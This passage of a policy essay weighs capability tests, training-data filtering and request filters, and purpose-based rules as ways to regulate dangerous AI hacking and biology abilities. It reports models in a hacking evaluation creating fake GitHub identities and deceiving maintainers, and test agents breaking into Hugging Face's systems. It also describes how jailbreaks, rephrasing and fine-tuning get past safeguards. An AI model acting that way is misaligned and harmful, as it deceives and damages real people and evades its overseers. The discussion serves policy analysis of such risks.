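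In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which Mythos Preview had done well, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

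The institute then built Zero Energy, its hardest range. It is the network of an invented company doing sensitive research, and it follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

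| Model | Range | Complete takeovers | Progress or typical effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 17 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
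| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The change since April is large, and it includes how the models succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts.

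The test is weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a real break-in. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching. Thesis9 notes that the network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, as it should when measuring ability, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

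### What a test can miss

A capability test records what a model did under particular conditions, and the model may be able to do more. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit in April, and the institute expected it to improve further with a larger budget. The institute also calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

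Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. An attacker also does not need a reliable model, because at a true rate of 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the failed attempts, but The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms.

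Developers also keep changing their models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones six times, up from three for the earlier version. Two equally able versions, given ten runs each, would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to solve, in three of ten attempts.

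Other people can add abilities to a model after its developer has finished. The consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, because attackers combine it with tools and with software that lets it act for long periods. If the weights are open, attackers can also fine-tune the model. They can get around its safeguards however well these performed in testing, as CAISI pointed out in an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

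Tests also become outdated as models improve. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the training data included solutions, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The model scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may explain some of the gap, but the newer flaws may also have been harder.

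A perfect score can show that a model has crossed a threshold set below the maximum, but it can't show how far past that threshold the model has gone or support a higher one. New tests take time to develop. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that leading models scored around 80% on one measure of hacking early in 2026, and that Mythos scored 93%, only slightly above the projection. If abilities follow a trend, regulators can prepare the next test before they need it. But a scale that ends at 100% leaves little room for a model to score far above the trend. On Anthropic's Firefox test, the number of exploits rose from two to 181, a far bigger jump. The AI Security Institute has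 also repeatedly raised its forecasts this year.

Testers also mostly look for harms that someone has thought of. Order 14409 has tests for hacking but none for biology. In July 2026 the institute was measuring hacking by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub and deceiving software maintainers. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, but these actions were not part of the exercise. It learned that the models could deceive people in this way only because they did so.

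Testing therefore carries its own risk. The same month, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the large exploit benchmark, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During such a pause, fewer test results are available for applying a rule based on measured ability.

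Finally, testers can only measure a model that exists. OpenAI can test during training, and a government can use a compute threshold to learn that a large run is coming, but by the time anyone detects a dangerous ability, a thief could already copy the weights. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes published their finding that the model could take over a weakly defended network. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot went ahead. The tests had identified the ability, but the two governments had no agreed rule that could have stopped a Chinese company from publishing the model.

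### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating forbids

The "Critical" rating is the best test so far of how a company responds when its own model may have reached a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

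By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was the first model to reach the threshold, which requires only one of the two abilities in the definition. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

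Outside testers agreed only in part. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that runs security evaluations, judged the model a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The AI Security Institute considers that Zero Energy supports the rating. The two judgments use "hardened" in different senses. Irregular's scores also help to reconcile them. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting flaws (100% against 85%) but hardly better at evading detection (52% against 51%), and nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so Astra didn't need to evade detection there.

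OpenAI then released the model. Its framework permits release when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. At launch it reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Everyone else got a model that OpenAI promotes in *GPT-6 Astra* for legal work and software engineering.

The line therefore forbids a model from having the ability without adequate safeguards, so judging whether a model is dangerous means judging how well its safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals within eight tries, but this overstates the danger because attempts are not independent and OpenAI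 also uses separate filters and monitors accounts.

Still, both kinds of test err toward making a release look safer than it is, because testers may miss things a dangerous model can do and ways around its safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already complained that the company did not make clear how much assurance would be enough. It also described the "Critical" threshold for hacking as extremely high, and a model reached that threshold about sixteen months after OpenAI published the framework.

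OpenAI released Astra, though someone who reads "Critical" in its ordinary sense might have expected the company to keep it to itself. The case for release is that defenders want the same ability as attackers. If they can't use it until attackers have an open-weight equivalent, they lose time they could have spent repairing flaws. But the safeguards already take away some of that time. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI conceded the limits would block some legitimate work on closing vulnerabilities. They could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

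Restrictions on individual requests still block some legitimate uses, but fewer than a ban on the model would have. That is probably a good trade for the lawyers and programmers who use Astra, but less so for a hospital's security team waiting for approval.

### How measured ability meets the criteria

A model's capabilities are much more closely tied to harm than its training compute is. A model that cannot find or exploit security flaws is little use to someone who wants it to do their hacking, however much compute went into training it, and even a small model is dangerous if it can. People can attack networks without AI, but these thresholds are meant to prevent the harm that AI adds, which does require a dangerous capability.

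An institute can test a published model whenever it likes, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model or to switch off a model's safeguards. Even with that help, tests show what a model can do more reliably than what it can't. A model that takes over a network in all twelve attempts is clearly able to do so, but one that fails all twelve might have succeeded if the testers had kept trying.

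Only closed models have the most advanced hacking ability for the first few months. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model could match the hacking skill of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027.

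Safeguards on closed models may help preserve the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US president, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 would have learned plenty about ordinary programming from Fable's answers but little about exploits, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attacks. That would explain the model's uneven scores, but so would slightly lower reliability at each step, which is enough to make a long exploit fail.

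A verbal definition can stay the same for years, since finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help will mean much the same in 2030. But the tests for that ability need replacing every few months, and the meaning of "hardened" will shift as defenders use the same models to improve their systems.

Measured capability is a more specific target than compute, because a hacking test can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. But it still covers Astra's legal work along with its browser exploits, and a security team's exploits along with an attacker's.

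## Defining the target by dangerous knowledge

Suppose a developer wants to keep Astra's skill at legal work and remove only what would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could withhold certain information from the model or its users instead of restricting the whole model. The target would be a body of knowledge, such as methods for making a virus more dangerous. Few lawyers or programmers would notice if their model lacked knowledge of advanced virology, so this rule should restrict much less harmless use than one covering the whole model. Whether it can work depends on how much of the danger comes from the model's knowledge.

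### Facts, skills and inferences

A model may have stored a fact, such as the temperature at which a particular chemical breaks down, or have a skill, such as debugging a program. It may also be able to infer something nobody taught it. For example, a model that has never been given instructions for opening a certain safe might work out how to do it from the maker's repair manual and a textbook on locks.

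Facts are easier to withhold than skills or inferences. A specialised fact appears in few documents, and a model trained on none of them usually can't guess it. A model learns skills from millions of ordinary examples, none of which matters much by itself, and hacking relies largely on skills needed for all programming. To prevent an inference, a developer would have to remove the harmless material it is drawn from, which honest users want. A model that reasons better can also reconstruct more of what was withheld.

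In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also distinguish knowledge from propensities. They do so to explain why filtering training data removed sensitive biology knowledge from their models, while other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small share of its training documents.

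### Three ways to withhold knowledge

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. They first define the unwanted subject, usually with labelled examples. A program then searches every document for signs of that subject, and a classifier scores the documents it flags. The developers delete whatever scores above a chosen threshold and train the model on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous material but also more harmless science.

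Unlearning starts from a finished model. Developers collect one set of texts about the unwanted subject and another about things the model should still know, then adjust the weights until the model does badly on the first set and about as well as before on the second. One such technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

Unlearning costs far less than training a new model, but it rarely lasts. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can undo existing techniques with at most several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that it is extremely hard to remove an ability once a model has it.

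The third method leaves the knowledge in the model and filters what people ask and what the model answers. Developers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, generate examples of both, and train a classifier on them. The classifier checks each request, and it can also check an answer as the model writes it and stop the answer partway. These filters protect only hosted services. Anthropic's Fable models have them, and the company can lift them for vetted users without retraining the model.

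### What filtering removed from language models

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, studied whether filtering training data could protect open-weight models. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched the training data for these terms and approved about 92% of its documents, leaving the rest for a classifier to review.

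The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the program had not cleared, which was 8.42% of the main training set. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, even with the classifier.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons research but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not make them noticeably worse at unrelated subjects.

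To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore their biology knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in other models, so a customer could remove that safeguard by accident.

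Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared pairs of models trained on filtered and unfiltered data sets of equal size. The filter removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and lowered the score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

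The two teams probably got different results partly because they accepted different losses. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much, while Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which no useful ability measurably declined. Chen and colleagues found that a more aggressive filter would first reduce the model's ability in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Their experiment also shows that filters are hard to judge in advance. A classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting sample documents. But when the team used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the remaining data did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. The sample documents were written by AI and probably differ from real ones. A regulator who approved filters based on such samples could have picked the worst one.

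Deleting a whole document because of one paragraph also removes a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, either by letting the model read them without learning from them or by replacing them with a blank. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about a thirtieth. On medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

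The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter much larger models. Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

Medicine, however, is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, while weapons knowledge is a narrow area closely related to ordinary science. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This suggests that removing all of virology would work better than removing only its most dangerous tenth, but it would also make the model much less useful to virologists.

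Most leading developers do some filtering, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. The practice is still uneven. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a new language model, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for particular harms to future work.

### Biological models and the data behind them

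Specialised biology models are small, take little compute to train and are usually open-weight, so compute thresholds and request filters do little to restrict them. Some developers have instead filtered the training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins.

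Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such exclusions in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and compared each model's ranking of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest when the training data included viral proteins, but by only 0.071 when it excluded them. For other proteins, the correlation rose by almost the same amount in both cases.

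The filter therefore weakened the models on the intended subject, but unevenly. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV, and the models predicted mutations in the influenza family nearly as well as before. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79.

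Language models are not much more expensive to attack. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand extra training steps cost little, but they expect good data to be harder to get. They took their documents and questions from a collection that had cost its creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering protects a model only as long as the deleted material is hard to get, and in the protein experiment anyone can download the sequences for free from public databases.

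Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control the data as well as the models. A proposal in the journal *Science* in February 2026 would sort biological data into five levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest rules would apply to the small share that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, and scientists would work with those data in secure computing systems.

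Controls suit laboratory measurements better than web text. Producing the measurements takes skilled people, equipment and often permission to handle the pathogen, so few laboratories can replace a data set that another withholds. Controls can also begin before anyone publishes the data. But they can do little about measurements that are already public, and they would slow the work of people who design vaccines and track outbreaks, who need these connections most. Countries would also have to agree on the controls, since a single laboratory could make the data available to everyone by publishing its results.

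### Kimi K3.1 Pro: the same idea applied to hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried to withhold hacking knowledge from a leading open-weight model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training after the first stage, across hundreds of fields at once. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) summarises Moonshot's account that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though security tasks come fairly close to that.

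Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming. It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

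| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

With the security material, the new training added 57.2 points to Kimi K3's score. Removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or a sixth. The raw scores understate the effect a little, because Moonshot counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, the removal would have cut the success rate per attempt from about 54% to 43%, which would make little difference to an attacker who can keep trying.

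Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test, the model scored above DeepSeek's before the removal and below it afterwards, so the release gave attackers little that they could not already download. The company also argued that open models help defenders check old software that nobody else reviews. Both points are reasonable for a single release, but if every developer measures itself against the best available model, the level of capability they all consider acceptable will keep rising. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are now on Hugging Face.

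Filtering removed nearly all the measured biology knowledge from the *Deep Ignorance* models but only a sixth of K3.1 Pro's progress at hacking, probably partly because hacking is mostly skill. Moonshot kept the general programming because customers pay for it, and that preserved much of the model's ability to write exploits. A model can also check an exploit by running it and try again within seconds if it fails. Testing a guess about a virus requires a laboratory, so a model that lacks a biological fact has no quick way to recover it.

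The experiments also differ in method. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had finished its pre-training, and filtered only the data used after that. The biology questions tested memory, whereas Moonshot gave its model the source code and a hint, which supplied most of the facts it needed. A fairer comparison would need a model trained from scratch on programming but not on security, and Moonshot has not published one.

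Removing dangerous knowledge more thoroughly would also hurt defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that security depends on investing in AI with attacking skills, and suggests restricting who can use the deepest of those skills.

### The arithmetic of request filters

A hosted service can keep the knowledge in the model and block only the dangerous requests. But malicious requests are so rare that even a filter with a small error rate flags many legitimate ones.

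Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 9,999,000 honest ones. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests stops 990 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it blocks 99,990 honest requests, and only about 1 in 100 blocked requests is malicious.

The result depends on how rare malicious requests are and on what happens after the first alarm:

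| Change to the example | Malicious requests stopped | Honest requests blocked | Malicious share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| A second check clears 99% of false alarms but also 5% of true ones | 941 | 1,000 | 48% |
| The filter reads only 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects, including all the malicious ones | 990 | 990 | 50% |

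A second check helps most if it uses information that the first one lacked. Anthropic's classifier for questions about nuclear weapons flagged some conversations that were about current events, and a second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The figures in the table assume that the two checks make mistakes independently. Difficult cases are often difficult for both, so real systems will do somewhat worse.

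A service can also make false alarms less harmful by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as happens with Fable. The customer gets a poorer answer but keeps the account. Some customers still get more false alarms than others, though. A virologist, for example, may trigger the filter every day.

Fewer false alarms would not help with the ten malicious requests that got through. A filter that stops 99% of attempts is very useful against fraud, where each success does limited damage, but even one complete answer may be too many for a weapon that could kill millions. People can also rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking parts to get past the filter. Filtering the training data is safer in this respect, because a model can't reveal a fact it never learned.

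### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

American law has tried to contain a body of dangerous knowledge since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of that year created a category called restricted data, which covers the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning that the law covers it from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. It stays secret until the government declassifies it.

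In 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no access to secrets, read public sources, interviewed people who knew the field, toured weapons plants and worked out the rest. The government asked a court to block the article, arguing that public facts could become restricted data once somebody combined them in the right way. Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home.

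The secret came out within six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress something that a private person has worked out alone.

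Morland inferred the missing part from the information that remained, as a capable model does with a filtered data set. The government had to claim that the inference itself was secret, which is difficult to enforce against a writer and probably harder against a model that answers millions of people. By suing, the government also revealed to the world that Morland was broadly right, since it would hardly have gone to court over a mistake.

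The leak did not enable any reader to build a hydrogen bomb, because readers still had no plutonium or enriched uranium. Control of these materials did not depend on secrecy, so it remained a barrier when secrecy failed. In biology, the need for laboratory equipment, samples and practical skill is a similar but weaker barrier. Hacking has almost no such barrier, since a working exploit and an internet connection may be enough.

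### Retrieval, fine-tuning and the list of forbidden facts

A model can still look up a fact it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. Models trained on filtered data did well, but models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstracts. The two methods therefore work well together, though no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. Many AI products now search the web for their users, which can give a model the information that was filtered out of its training data.

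O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the page, the attacker could have found it too, so the model adds little. This is a good answer when the attacker needs a single fact, but it is less convincing when the attacker needs someone to choose among fifty papers, explain them and say why an experiment failed. That help comes from general skill in biology, which filtering is meant to preserve.

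Fine-tuning can also add more dangerous knowledge than a developer removed. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven people used further training to improve the hacking ability of existing open-weight models. Developers can test for this danger before they release a model. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had fine-tuned its open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and had included web browsing in the biology training. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for biology. Such a test shows more about an open model than testing only the version its developer wants people to use, but the result applies only to the training methods and data of that time.

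If a government wanted every developer to withhold the same knowledge, it would have to tell them what to look for. A precise list of dangerous facts would be useful to the people it was meant to hinder. A classifier has the same weakness, because anyone could run it over the web to find the documents it was built to remove. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution.

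The more specific a list of dangerous knowledge is, the more dangerous it is to publish. Officials could show a secret list to a few trusted companies, but smaller developers and outside critics could not check it, as already happens with the secret hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. Officials could instead publish a vague list. An instruction to remove all advanced virology reveals little, but it would hinder honest virologists far more than an instruction to remove twenty particular results.

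### How knowledge meets the criteria

This target is attractive mainly because it is specific. A filter can take sensitive biology out of a model and leave law, literature and programming intact, which neither a compute threshold nor a capability threshold can do. Within biology, dangerous and harmless material are much harder to separate. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier on the documents that the keyword search had flagged in the last part of the training data, it cleared nearly half of them.

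An attacker may well need certain facts, but can get many of them from scientific papers, search engines or other models. Withholding a fact from one model prevents harm only if that model would have been the easiest way for the attacker to find and understand it.

Most text isn't scarce, because anyone can copy it. The exception is new, unpublished laboratory data that few people can produce, which is the closest equivalent to fissile material when the target is dangerous knowledge.

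Outsiders can't tell what a model has learned from its weights, and they rarely see its training data. They can test it with questions, but poor answers may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it has only learned not to reveal it. Fine-tuning helps distinguish the two cases, because hidden knowledge tends to come back quickly.

A dangerous fact can stay dangerous for decades, so the target is stable in one sense, but the work of withholding it keeps changing. Scientists publish new results every week, and as models get better at reasoning, they may be able to infer the fact by combining papers that were once harmless.

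Even a perfect list of dangerous knowledge would include facts that vaccine researchers need. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to train a model so that the sensitive knowledge is concentrated in a small part of its weights. Developers can then delete that part from the public version and, if they can identify trusted scientists, keep the full version for them.

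## Defining the target by purpose or by user

A developer that keeps a full model for trusted scientists separates permitted from forbidden cases by who the user is or what the user means to do, and no longer by what is in the model. Older laws use both criteria. A pharmacist may keep drugs that a customer may not, and poisoning someone is a crime whatever the poison.

### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

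The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the best-developed ban based on purpose. Its negotiators faced a severe dual-use problem. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Article II of the treaty counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. This rule is known as the general-purpose criterion.

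The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for peaceful work such as farming, industry and medicine, for protection against chemical weapons, for military purposes that do not rely on toxicity, and for law enforcement. It forbids all other uses, so a state can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. Novichoks were not on the treaty's lists of chemicals, but the ban already covered them. Member states added them to the lists the following year.

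Inspectors can't observe intent, so the treaty uses quantity as evidence of it. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the "principle of consistency". A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only small amounts of nerve agent, so a warehouse full of it would be inconsistent with that purpose. The treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look. The more peaceful uses a chemical has, the more of it a plant can handle before inspectors may visit. The figures below for Schedules 2 and 3 and for other plants come from *Thresholds*, published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

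| Group | Peaceful use | Level at which a plant is open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Little or none | Any declared production |
| Schedule 2 | Limited | 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Large-scale industry | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Very common | 200 tonnes a year |

International inspectors concentrate on the listed chemicals and the largest plants, so national governments have to enforce the rest of the criterion. Pearson's *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* (2006) found that analysts had long recognised the importance of this task but had paid little attention to how governments might do it. Quantity is also poor evidence against someone who does not stockpile. Pearson argues that Iraq wanted chemical weapons for use at a time of its own choosing,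 so it could have relied on readily available chemicals and kept no store for inspectors to find. Terrorists also choose when to attack, so they could do the same.

A government could easily copy the first half of the criterion by forbidding anyone to prepare an attack with any AI model. The second half is much harder. A bank and a ransomware gang each need only one copy of a model's weights, so no quantity is suspicious. The nearest substitute for quantity is the pattern of a user's requests. Requesting exploits for one client's servers is consistent with a penetration tester's job, but requesting them for 400 unrelated companies is not. To notice this, someone has to see all the requests.

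Export law already has purpose-based rules that can apply to AI. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes "catch-all" controls, under which an exporter needs a licence even for software that is not on a control list if it is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls suit a program built for one customer better than a general model sold to everyone. Officials rarely see software cross a border, some companies do not realise they are exporters, and the law generally exempts software that is already public.

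### Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponisation

Gupta and Reddie, who objected that compute had replaced the harm it was supposed to measure, define that harm as AI weaponisation. They use the term for the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to do people harm, whether bodily, psychological or digital, or to give one side in a conflict a decisive advantage over the other. A system also counts if it would "materially facilitate" either result.

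One proposed definition borrows its approach from international humanitarian law, which regulates weapons largely by their effects and how people use them. Because the definition does not depend on model size, it can cover small systems that a compute threshold would miss, such as a detector trained on Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin data set for recognising radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

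The "intentional employment" criterion works as well for a general model as for a narrow one, and it distinguishes a terrorist from a toxicologist who asks the same question. But Gupta and Reddie accept that intent is hard to prove and that a rule based on it alone would prevent little, so they add "objective immediate capability".

This addition brings the capability problem back. Gupta and Reddie write that a system able to generate exploits for unknown flaws has a weaponised capability because of its performance, whatever its developer intended. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra can both do this, so both would count, even when someone is using them for a harmless task such as drafting a will. Because "or" joins the two halves of the phrase, a model with this capability meets the definition even if its purpose is innocent. Gupta and Reddie say they can exclude a large model with benign uses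 if there is no credible way to misuse it, but there is always a credible way to misuse a general model that hacks this well.

The word "immediate" means that the harm must be possible at once or after trivial modification, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets is not a weapon. This boundary is sensible for narrow models but much less clear for general ones, because users can cheaply train away refusals. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models' missing abilities for less than $80, and the definition gives no way to decide whether that modification was trivial.

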